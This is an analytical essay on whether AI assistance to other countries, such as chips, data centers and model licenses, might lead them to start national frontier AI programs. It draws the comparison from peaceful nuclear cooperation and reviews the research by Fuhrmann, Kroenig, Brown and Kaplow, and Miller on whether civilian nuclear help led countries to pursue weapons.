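# Does civilian AI assistance lead to national frontier programs, as atomic assistance led to weapons programs?

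## Atomic assistance, AI assistance and the argument that links them

In peaceful nuclear cooperation, one state supplies another with nuclear equipment, materials or expertise for civilian use. Governments signed more than 2,000 agreements for such transfers between 1950 and 2000, and *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that recipient countries were more likely to start nuclear weapons programs later. A similar trade in artificial intelligence (AI) has grown up in the 2020s. In AI assistance, companies, most of them American, supply other countries with advanced chips, data centers, models, training and engineering help for civilian use. The question is whether countries that receive this assistance also become more likely to build AI systems to rival the supplier's.

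### Atoms for Peace

For eight years after Hiroshima, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law made the whole program secret and in effect banned exports. By 1953 that policy was becoming less useful. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in August 1953, and it would soon be able to offer reactors abroad. American officials feared this would give Moscow a huge propaganda victory in the developing world, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

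In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight D. Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for agriculture, medicine and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". He also said that the knowledge behind the bomb would spread anyway to other countries, "possibly all others".

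The agency was established as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but the US government acted sooner. In August 1954 Congress changed the law so that American firms could export nuclear technology to any country that promised not to make weapons with it. By December officials had a plan, the *Program to Develop Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1954), which included a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, help with building research reactors in friendly countries (enriched fuel included), and courses for foreigners at Oak Ridge. Research reactors are small and make neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes instead of electricity. The Argonne school opened in March 1955 with 40 students from 20 countries, who took a seven-month course in unclassified reactor theory and technology. By Argonne's count, it had taken in 800 students by the time it closed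 in 1965.

The progress report forwarded with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, which covers the year to June 1959, gives the best picture of the program's size. The United States then had 43 agreements in force with 41 countries, 30 of them for research and 13 for power. Seventeen American-made research reactors were running abroad, and 16 more were under construction. The United States had sent out 286 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and 1,021 foreigners had taken its formal courses. It had also awarded 19 grants of $350,000 toward research reactors, or $6.65 million in all. The projects cost about $47 million in total, so roughly six-sevenths of the money came from elsewhere, presumably from the recipients. A government that spends its own money on a reactor usually ends up with an agency and a staff to run it.

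The Soviet Union also had an atomic assistance program. By 1959 it had supplied research reactors to five Eastern European countries, China and Egypt, and had helped Yugoslavia build one.

### What a reactor program shares with a bomb program

American officials had described the problem years before Eisenhower's speech. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, a State Department plan for international control of atomic energy, concluded that its peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

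A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or above, but weapon builders prefer more than 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the fuel burns, and chemists can then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

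Reactor designers can reduce the plutonium a reactor makes by using more highly enriched uranium, but that fuel can itself be used in a bomb. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) compares fuels for a 40-megawatt reactor. On natural uranium, the reactor makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon, but its fresh fuel is of very little concern. On weapon-grade uranium, it makes less than 100 grams of plutonium but needs about 30 kilograms of fresh fuel a year, and the IAEA considers 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. Fuel enriched to about 20 percent is the least attractive for weapons when both routes are considered together. The United States offered foreign buyers fuel at that level in 1955. Three years later it began exporting highly enriched fuel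 as well, mainly because reactors performed better on it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, more than 25 tons of American highly enriched uranium eventually went to 30 countries, and more than 11 tons of Soviet material went abroad.

Skills overlap as well. A weapons program would want to hire people who can run a reactor, handle radioactive fuel behind shielding and keep track of it to the gram. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, gives an example that involves both equipment and practice. Between 1957 and 1979 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers for work on radioactive material. From 1988 to 1992 Iran ran covert reprocessing experiments on fuel pellets it had irradiated in that reactor.

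Civilian and weapons technology overlap only partially. A research reactor doesn't give a country the abilities closest to a bomb: enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design. Foreign help with those is called sensitive nuclear assistance, and most civilian agreements stopped short of it. But officials knew that ordinary help carried some risk. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned in 1955 that without effective controls even India "would go into the weapons business" once it had some plutonium, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

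### Chips, data centers and frontier models

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems through it and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. This takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are good at it because they do thousands of calculations at once. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which companies wire together in a data center, a building that supplies power, cooling and fast connections.

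After training, the same kind of hardware can run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Inference can often run on fewer cutting-edge chips than frontier training (Winter-Levy 2024, *The AI Export Dilemma*).

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, so the threshold rises as models improve. A country that matches the leading models of two years ago has built something useful but is not at the frontier. A national frontier program is a state-backed effort to train frontier models under the country's own control.

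AI assistance covers several quite different purchases. Some governments get hosted compute, meaning chips located in their country but run by a foreign company. Others get chips that a national company can use as it likes, a license for a foreign model, or engineers to adapt an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates, went ahead with US approval and, reportedly, security conditions. The US government now promotes American AI abroad through its own export program.

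Buyers and sellers use the term "sovereign AI" loosely, for anything from local data storage to full independence. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration that took it to mean "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). If they meant this literally, few of those countries could afford it.

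AI chips have no obvious equivalent to the 20 percent enrichment line that, however imperfectly, separated material for civilian reactors from material of direct use in a bomb. A data center that a ministry buys to run chatbots contains the sort of hardware that could train a model. Whether it could train a frontier model depends on the amount of hardware and the expertise of the people using it.

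### The seeding claim in six premises

The seeding claim is that civilian assistance raises the chance that the recipient later starts an independent program. Of the 41 countries that had American agreements in mid-1959, Britain already had the bomb and four others (France, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) went on to build one. Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea also had agreements, and the Arms Control Association counts them as cases where the young nonproliferation system caught and stopped a diversion to military use. Most of the rest never came near a weapon. India was not among the 41, though it had bought American heavy water for a reactor in 1955. This count can't show whether assistance raised the chance of a weapons program, because it leaves out how countries without help behaved, but it does show that a real effect could be modest.

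To carry the claim over from reactors to AI takes six premises:

1. Peaceful nuclear cooperation made weapons pursuit more likely. (Weapons pursuit is the start of an actual effort to build nuclear weapons, whether or not it succeeds.)
2. It did so by building expertise and constituencies. A constituency is a domestic group, such as an agency, a firm or a body of scientists, that gains from a program and presses for its growth.
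3. AI has a comparable outcome, the national frontier program.
4. AI assistance builds comparable expertise and constituencies.
5. The supplier's hold over the recipient does not cancel the effect.
6. The pattern is not a selection effect, a false appearance of cause that arises when the states that already want a program are the ones that seek help.

Premise 1 rests largely on Fuhrmann's statistics, which other scholars dispute. If that premise were wrong, AI assistance might still lead to national frontier programs, but the nuclear record would be no reason to think so.

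Premise 2 matters a good deal because whether the atomic precedent applies to AI depends on how civilian programs led to bombs. AI has nothing very similar to the plutonium left in spent fuel, but if civilian programs led to bombs mainly through people and institutions, a chip deal might have the same effect. The Arms Control Association's account supports this second explanation. According to the association, cheap foreign help allowed advocates of nuclear energy, including some in countries with no program, to convince their leaders that reactors, enrichment and reprocessing were attainable. Fuhrmann goes further, arguing that even training nuclear scientists raises the risk of proliferation.

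The comparison of outcomes in premise 3 is loose. After a nuclear test, a country has the bomb, whereas a frontier model goes out of date within months. AI is also a general-purpose technology, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats that as reason enough to drop the nuclear analogy for AI policy.

A respectable body of opinion disagrees with premise 4. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad in order to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The reasoning is that a country with good foreign AI has less reason to build its own. If so, assistance would substitute for a national program and make one less likely, which is the opposite of the seeding claim.

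Premise 5 concerns the supplier's hold over recipients, which could well be tighter for chips than it was for reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls a list of goods with both civilian and weapons uses, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). But this concentration gives the supplier leverage only if it is willing to use it. American rules in the 1950s "ordinarily" required recipients to return used fuel and accept inspections, but officials did not enforce the rules very strictly.

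Premise 6 may be the hardest to establish, because the evidence from the nuclear cases is mixed. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had no nuclear program before the Americans promoted one. In India, Homi Bhabha, the head of the nuclear energy effort, needed no persuading and lobbied for his country to be the first recipient of American material under the new export policy. By 1959, according to the report that Lay forwarded, American agreements already covered most of the countries with any interest in cooperating. Interest and assistance went together, so it is difficult to separate their effects. The same difficulty arises with AI, because Saudi Arabia and the Emirates want to be major players and are also among the keenest customers.

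### Nuclear precedents in AI governance research

Researchers often use nuclear history to think about AI, but mostly to study questions other than assistance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw explicit lessons from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Some researchers study the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Others adapt deterrence theory, ask whether AI needs its own IAEA, or propose controls on chips modeled on those for fissile material.

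Critics of the analogy usually object that the technologies are too different. Hatz replies that much of the work using the analogy doesn't need them to be alike. She says the nuclear comparison supplies concepts for strategic competition, gives warnings about what failed, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. That defense is fair for the literature she covers, but it does little to defend the seeding claim, which is a causal prediction and holds only if AI assistance changes recipients in roughly the way that reactors and training courses did.

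Atoms for Peace appears in this literature chiefly as a model to copy. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) uses Eisenhower's program as the template for a bargain that Hatz summarizes as domestic regulation of frontier AI, broad sharing of its benefits, and coordinated limits on what non-members can buy. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho 2023) cites Fuhrmann's 2009 article and a later study of IAEA technical cooperation and proliferation, so AI researchers have had access to the nuclear finding for some years. Some writers on AI also make the general point that Atoms for Peace sped up proliferation in some countries. Yet Hatz, who used "atoms for peace" as a search term, reports no work that concludes from this that civilian AI assistance could seed national frontier programs, and nobody appears to have argued that comparison in print since.

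The closest argument to the seeding claim does not draw on the nuclear finding. Setting out the case for tight export controls, Winter-Levy writes that if the United States approves the export of major computing clusters and advanced model weights, other actors might enter the race to advanced AI, and competition among three or four players would leave each less room for testing and safeguards. The concern is that exports would make other countries able to compete. The seeding claim adds that the hardware, and the people who come to depend on it, may also make those countries want to compete. Winter-Levy also reports the opposite fear, common among those who favor wide exports, that refusing to sell would push other countries to develop their own supply chains, as American controls on commercial satellites may have spurred rival space industries.

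## The finding that peaceful nuclear cooperation led to weapons programs

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, made the main attempt to measure whether civilian nuclear help affects whether countries pursue nuclear weapons. He argued in a 2009 article, and at greater length in his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), that this help made countries more likely to start a weapons program and to finish a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat.

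### Why help with reactors might tempt a leader

Fuhrmann argues that foreign nuclear help lowers the expected cost of a bomb and makes a leader more confident that an attempt to build one would succeed. A leader who is considering a bomb has to guess how much it would cost and whether the country's scientists could build it. If the country has no reactors and hardly any nuclear engineers, they probably couldn't. Foreign help provides equipment that the country would otherwise have to build or smuggle in, and people who have practiced using it.

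Cheaper bombs don't by themselves give anyone a reason to want one. In Fuhrmann's account much of the motive comes from outside, from a hostile neighbor or a military crisis, which is why he expects assistance and threats to work together. A simple inequality captures the logic. Let *V* be the value a leader puts on having the bomb, *p* the chance that a program succeeds, and *C* its expected cost. The leader starts a program if

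*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose a weapons program costs 6 units with or without foreign help, and that the help raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. A leader in a quiet region values the bomb at 10, so help raises the expected benefit (the chance of success times the bomb's value) from 2 to 5, which is still less than the cost. A leader with a dangerous neighbor values the bomb at 20, so help raises the expected benefit from 4 to 10, and a program looks worthwhile. In this example, neither the threat nor the help would have been enough alone.

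In a summary of the book, Fuhrmann wrote that the danger is greatest when a country accumulates assistance and then faces an international crisis. A country could therefore run its reactors peacefully for many years and still be closer to a weapons program than before, because it would already have the equipment and trained staff when a crisis came. Anyone who checked on the recipients after five years might see no effect.

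Henry Sokolski, a nonproliferation specialist, stressed the role of materials. He argued that even supposedly proliferation-resistant power plants make plutonium that could be used in a weapon, and that their fresh fuel can speed up the production of uranium for weapons. But Fuhrmann found that training, which supplies no nuclear material, also raised the risk, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the knowledge people gain.

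Fuhrmann's policy advice fits this reading. In the same summary, he proposed that suppliers require their customers not to build their own enrichment or reprocessing plants after acquiring the relevant knowledge. He doubted that inspections alone would be enough, since Iran, Iraq, Libya and South Korea had shown that a motivated state could get around the rules fairly easily.

### What Fuhrmann counted

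Fuhrmann built his data from an earlier edition of James Keeley's *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, looking for treaties that promised actual transfers. The recent edition covers reactors, fuel supply, fusion, safeguards, safety, regulation and emergency cooperation, but excludes multilateral agreements.

Counting agreements is a rather coarse way to measure assistance. *nca_df*, a version of the dataset for the statistical software R, opens with five agreements between the United States and Canada. The first, from 1955, is labeled "comprehensive power". The other four, from 1969 to 1988, are labeled "intangibles", presumably exchanges of knowledge. Each counts as one agreement, so a simple tally gives a broad treaty on nuclear power the same weight as a promise to share information. The total also depends on which agreements the coder includes. The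 dataset released with the book has just over 1,500 agreements, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2009 article, even though it covers a slightly longer period, from 1945 to 2003.

The unit of analysis is the country-year, so Brazil in 1970 and Brazil in 1971 are separate observations. For each one, the researcher records how much assistance the country has had and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons. Once a country starts a program, it drops out of the analysis of starts, because it can't start again while the program is running. A separate analysis covers acquisition, and a country stays in that one until it has its first bomb. The seeding claim depends only on the result on starts.

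Acquisition is usually easier to date than pursuit because a test or a first assembled weapon marks it, although Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Governments hide weapons programs, and scientists often explore the idea long before a leader commits to it. Researchers commonly look for firmer evidence than interest, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on equipment with no civilian use. Careful researchers can still date the start of the same program several years apart, and in some cases that would change whether an agreement came before or after the program began.

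Rich industrial countries sign more nuclear cooperation agreements and are also better able to build a bomb, so agreements and weapons programs would be correlated even if assistance had no effect. To account for this, proliferation researchers usually control for wealth, industrial capacity, military disputes and rivalries, an alliance with a nuclear-armed protector, the type of government, and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose non-nuclear members promise not to build the bomb. They fit a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which estimates how the probability of a weapons program changes with assistance among countries that are alike on the other variables. To test whether threats strengthen the effect, they add an interaction term, the product of assistance and threat, which lets the effect of assistance vary with the level of threat.

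Fuhrmann reported strong statistical support for his argument on both outcomes and included short case studies of India and Pakistan. The relationship held for research reactors, power reactors and training, and he concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

### From relative risk to yearly risk

In his summary of the book, Fuhrmann described countries that accumulate assistance as "much more likely" to want nuclear weapons and to succeed in building them. This is a relative risk. The risk for a single country also depends on how common weapons programs are, and they are very rare.

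Around 15 countries began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000, though lists differ by a few. The world had about 140 independent states on average over those years, which makes roughly 7,000 country-years. The chance that a given country started a program in a given year was therefore about 0.2 percent.

Suppose assistance triples the risk. The tripling and the starting probabilities in this table are made up for illustration and aren't Fuhrmann's estimates, but they're consistent with an average of about 0.2 percent.

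| Country | Chance of starting a program in a given year | Chance of starting one within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, no assistance | 0.1% | 2% |
| No threat, assistance | 0.3% | 6% |
| Serious threat, no assistance | 0.5% | 10% |
| Serious threat, assistance | 1.5% | 26% |

The 20-year figures come from multiplying together the yearly chances of *not* starting a program. For a safe country with assistance, that is 0.997 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.94, which leaves a 6 percent chance of a program. So even with the risk tripled, 94 out of 100 such countries would not have started one in 20 years. But a supplier who helped all 100 would have caused about four additional weapons programs, which most people would consider a lot.

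In the table, assistance triples the yearly risk in both kinds of country, which adds 0.2 percentage points in the safe country and 1 point in the threatened one. Assistance can therefore raise the risk by more in dangerous regions even if its relative effect is the same everywhere.

None of these ratios would transfer directly to AI. If four in ten recipients of AI assistance were going to start a national frontier program anyway, assistance couldn't triple that share, because the result would exceed 100 percent. An effect would have to show up in some other way, perhaps in how early the programs begin or how much governments spend on them.

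The estimates are also uncertain because weapons programs are rare. If the 7,000 country-years were split evenly between countries with and without assistance, and 10 of the 15 programs began in the first group, assistance would appear to double the risk. If a historian then redated two of those 10 programs to before the assistance arrived, the split would be 8 to 7 and the effect would almost vanish. A real regression is more complicated, but it relies on the same few weapons programs. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) disputed the article within about a year in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Miller (2017) later challenged the broader link between nuclear energy and the bomb in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

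### Did would-be proliferators ask for the help?

Fuhrmann's first protection against a selection effect is to relate weapons programs to the assistance that countries had accumulated beforehand. This accounts for a government that starts a weapons program and then seeks reactors, but not for a leader who privately wants a bomb, spends ten years collecting civilian technology and only then orders a weapons program. Case studies can help with the second problem, because a historian can look for signs of what leaders wanted when they signed cooperation agreements.

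An agreement also requires a willing supplier. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same agreements to study why countries gave help. He found that they wanted to strengthen their allies, build ties with the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, support other democracies. Concern about proliferation explained very little. Elsewhere, Fuhrmann wrote that suppliers were trying to buy cooperation. Washington's help to Iran, for example, was meant to strengthen an alliance and influence Iranian policy on oil prices.

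This partly helps his theory. If suppliers chose recipients for their own reasons, the countries that got help were not simply the ones that most wanted a bomb, so comparing them with other countries is fairer. But a country that shares an enemy with its supplier is likely to face threats, which give it a reason to want nuclear weapons whether or not anyone sends it a reactor. Much therefore depends on how well the controls measure danger. A count of past military disputes, for instance, would miss a government that expects to be attacked next year or has stopped trusting its protector.

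### A second test, on the IAEA's own projects

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a different kind of assistance, the IAEA's technical cooperation program, which provides member states with equipment, training and visiting experts. Many of its projects are unrelated to energy, such as using radiation to treat cancer or control insect pests. Others concern the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining through fuel production and reactors to the handling of spent fuel.

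Using data that begin in 1972, Brown and Kaplow found that countries that received fuel-cycle projects were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Because the help came through an international agency, their result depends less on one supplier's alliances than Fuhrmann's does. The selection problem remains and may be worse, since governments request these projects themselves, and a government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to request help with the fuel cycle.

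Their result is also narrower than Fuhrmann's claim that almost any civilian help raises the risk, because it concerns assistance close to the steps a weapons program needs. The nearest equivalent in AI would be teaching local engineers to train large models. Licensing a foreign chatbot to a ministry would be closer to the cancer clinic.

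## Objections to the nuclear finding

Fuhrmann's article appeared in International Security, where Bluth and colleagues disputed it and he replied. One of the four critics, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, had already published a statistical study that supports a much narrower conclusion, that nuclear weapons spread when countries get help with the last steps toward a bomb, and that help with reactors may even make a bomb less likely.

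### Whether ordinary civilian help matters

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) stud 
ies sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. It counts help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design, as well as large transfers of weapons-grade material. It excludes scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services and reactors of every kind. Twelve countries met this definition of a recipient: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

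Sensitive help lets a country copy a working design and learn from engineers who have already made the mistakes. It also saves money and can bring a country close to a bomb before other governments have time to object. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this kind of help. Controlling for trade and the usual other factors, he estimated that sensitive help multiplied by about eight the yearly risk that a country without the bomb would get one. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons program, he estimated that it multiplied the risk by more than four.

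Kroenig reported in a footnote that countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were *less* likely to acquire the bomb. This held in every model he ran, and the difference was statistically significant in some of them. Fuhrmann had reported the opposite for both kinds of reactor. Kroenig suggested that the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working, since its members give up the bomb and get civilian technology in return.

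The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig measured which countries got the bomb, while the seeding claim is about which countries started trying. Pakistan launched its weapons program in early 1972, and Kroenig dates its first sensitive help, from France, to 1974. That help can't explain why Pakistan started the program, though it may well explain how Pakistan succeeded. Kroenig says his result for sensitive help was similar when he looked at pursuit instead of acquisition, but he reports no such check for reactors.

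Kroenig's reactor measure is also crude. It changes from no to yes when a country imports its first reactor and never changes again, so a country with one small research reactor counts the same as one with several imported power plants. Fuhrmann expected the danger to come from accumulated help combined with a security threat. Kroenig assumed that capability and threat each add to the risk separately, so his model could easily miss a combined effect.

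The line between sensitive and ordinary help is also blurry, as Kroenig acknowledges. He counts hot cells for reprocessing plants as sensitive, yet he dates Iran's first sensitive help to 1984 at the earliest, years after American hot cells arrived there. The fuel-cycle projects that Brown and Kaplow studied fall between the two categories.

Another objection is that the eightfold figure depends on the history of three countries, China, Israel and Pakistan. Kroenig's result held when he removed them from the data one at a time, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. He says this is unsurprising because only one country would then be left that received sensitive help and went on to build a bomb.

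Kroenig makes a good case that sensitive help matters a lot to a country trying to finish a bomb, but his evidence that ordinary help has no effect on whether a country starts a weapons program is much weaker.

### Power reactors and weapons programs

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, looked at whether a country had a nuclear energy program rather than what help it had received. He defined a program as a power reactor in operation or under construction. He excluded research reactors because many countries that have them, from Ghana to Norway, never developed nuclear power. Energy programs are also much bigger, and he thought they would have different political weaknesses.

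By his count, 28 countries had energy programs between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons, including several in dangerous places, such as Finland, Japan and both Germanys. Seventeen countries did pursue weapons at some time after 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid. Seven of the 17 had no energy program while they did so, and another five began building power reactors only after starting on weapons.

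That leaves Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, and some of these cases are doubtful. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but work had stopped during the war with Iraq, when the weapons program started. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating 11 months after its weapons program started. Only Argentina had a working power reactor beforehand, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

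This kind of count can't show whether energy programs raise the risk, since most countries without reactors never pursued weapons either. So Miller compared yearly rates from 1954 to 2000, and his result depended on the definition he used.

| Definition of an energy program | Yearly chance of starting a weapons program, without one | Yearly chance, with one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
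| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

On the broader definition, the yearly chance of starting a weapons program is more than twice as high in countries with energy programs. This apparent support for Fuhrmann rests on few cases, with 4 starts in 780 country-years with an energy program and 11 in 5,418 without. (One of the five countries seems to drop out, presumably because Miller measured reactors a year before weapons pursuit.) On the narrower definition, only 1 start occurred in a country with an energy program and 14 occurred in countries without one, so reclassifying three weapons programs reverses the apparent effect.

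Even the larger gap could be due to chance. If energy programs made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten, and researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty.

Miller's bigger concern was that countries with power reactors tend to be rich and industrial, which could account for the gap by itself. An energy program multiplied the odds of starting a weapons program by about 2.7 when the model controlled only for the passage of time. Excluding Iran lowered the figure to about 2.1, which was no longer close to statistical significance. With Iran included and controls for wealth and industrial capacity added, the figure was 1.4. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven in that model.

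Miller ran nine main models, combining three measures of energy programs with three sets of controls. In seven of them, energy programs were associated with a slightly lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, but the effect was not reliably different from zero in any of the nine. He found similar results using two other research teams' lists of weapons programs.

His main models don't control for cooperation agreements or sensitive assistance, a choice that favors the view he was disputing. If energy programs lead to bombs because they bring in foreign technology, a model that held foreign technology constant would hide the effect he was looking for.

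The null result rests on few weapons programs, and Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power. By a rough calculation from the raw figures on the broader definition, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of a fifth to an eightfold increase. Miller replies that if there were a large effect, he would expect large positive estimates with wide margins of error, but most of his estimates were small and negative. I find this fairly persuasive against a large effect.

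The objection is less persuasive against a modest effect. If a country without an energy program has a 0.2 percent chance of starting a weapons program each year, multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises its chance over 20 years from about 4 percent to 5.5 percent. Data on about 15 weapons programs could never confirm or rule out a difference that small, but it might matter to a supplier with 40 customers.

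### How a power program can hold a country back

Miller accepts that a nuclear power program makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but he argues that it also makes it politically harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

A power program makes weapons harder to pursue partly because it attracts attention. A government that builds power reactors buys equipment from foreign firms for years, employs scientists whom foreign intelligence agencies can identify, and usually has to accept international inspections. Miller tested this on 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons program in 15 percent of assessments when the country had an energy program, and in 52 percent when it didn't.

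Foreign analysts were right roughly a third of the time, whether or not a country had a nuclear energy program. When a country had power reactors, their mistakes were mostly overestimates. An analyst who suspects too much is still a problem for a leader who wants to keep a program quiet. Miller points out that governments may also have declassified an unrepresentative set of assessments.

Iraq shows how a country seeking nuclear weapons can benefit from doing without reactors. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program there and judged that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on a reactor from abroad. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

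Attention to a country's nuclear program can lead to sanctions. The United States had sanctions in place in 29 percent of the years when a country pursued nuclear weapons alongside an energy program, compared with 9 percent of the years when a country pursued them without one.

Sanctions also hurt more if a country relies on nuclear electricity. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. Taiwan was one of the countries that depended on foreign fuel. In the 1970s it imported more than 80 percent of its energy and was counting on nuclear power to change that. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over their nuclear program, most said Taiwan had to give in. They expected nuclear plants to supply half its electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel.

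Sweden's nuclear energy program similarly became one of the reasons it did not build a bomb. Swedish officials had designed the program in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, however, its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. Swedish engineers then concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the uranium would come from the United States and be subject to inspections.

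In Japan, the civilian program created a constituency that opposed nuclear weapons. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear industry officials objected even to considering a bomb, because that might harm their plans to reprocess spent fuel. The people who gain from a civilian program may prefer to protect what they have, which complicates premise 2's assumption that they will press for the next step.

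Miller's figures on intelligence and sanctions describe countries that had already started weapons programs, but premise 1 is about the decision to start. These obstacles can prevent a start only if leaders expect them. The evidence that leaders do comes mainly from Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, which were all allies or friends of the United States, and Miller calls them easy cases.

The obstacles also failed when suppliers didn't enforce them. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired the bomb while they had energy programs. The United States never imposed sanctions on France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South Africa was also under sanctions for apartheid, so its leaders believed that giving up the bomb wouldn't end the sanctions.

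So Miller's near-zero effect comes from a period when the United States sold much of the world's nuclear technology and was often willing to withhold it. In *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a policy brief based on the article, Miller warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry could weaken these restraints. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe explains the spread of nuclear weapons largely by how suppliers, buyers and the powers that try to block sales interact. She worries that the conditions for blocking competition among suppliers may be eroding.

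### Why Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right

Fuhrmann and Miller seem to contradict each other, but they counted different things, as did the other researchers in this dispute.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | Pursuit and acquisition | Higher risk |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | Pursuit | Higher risk |
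| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | Acquisition | Much higher risk |
| Kroenig | Any foreign help to build a reactor | Acquisition | Lower risk, not always significant |
| Miller | Power reactors in operation or under construction | Pursuit and acquisition | No reliable difference |

Miller lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are among the seven countries that, by Miller's count, pursued nuclear weapons without an energy program. The same five cases can therefore raise the estimated risk of pursuing weapons for countries with assistance in Fuhrmann's study and for countries without an energy program in Miller's. Some of the agreements may have come after the weapons program began, so the five aren't automatically evidence for Fuhrmann.

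The studies treat Taiwan and South Korea differently because of timing. Both countries had nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States by 1959, launched weapons programs later, and began building power reactors shortly after that, in the 1970s. Civilian help therefore came before the weapons programs if measured by agreements, but after them if measured by power reactors.

Miller offers a substantive reason for the difference. Training courses, research reactors and visiting experts give a country knowledge that the supplier can't take back, and the recipient loses little if a small cooperation agreement ends. A country that gets a large share of its electricity from imported reactors and fuel has also gained knowledge, but it has a lot to lose. On this account, the riskiest recipient would be a country that has learned a lot and depends little on its supplier.

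I think this is probably right, although nobody has tested it directly. A proper test would put agreements, reactors and fuel dependence in the same model and compare countries with similar training and different degrees of dependence. The result would most likely be inconclusive because there are only around 15 weapons programs to study.

The one remaining disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller is about nuclear power agreements. Fuhrmann found that these agreements, considered separately, were associated with more weapons pursuit. Miller correctly replies that many of them never led to a power reactor, but this leaves open whether the ones that did were harmless.

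### Selection effects and too few cases

Selection could bias these results in either direction. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began pursuing weapons before they began power reactors, so ignoring the dates would double the number of cases in which nuclear energy seemed to lead to weapons. Sweden planned for both reactors and weapons from the start.

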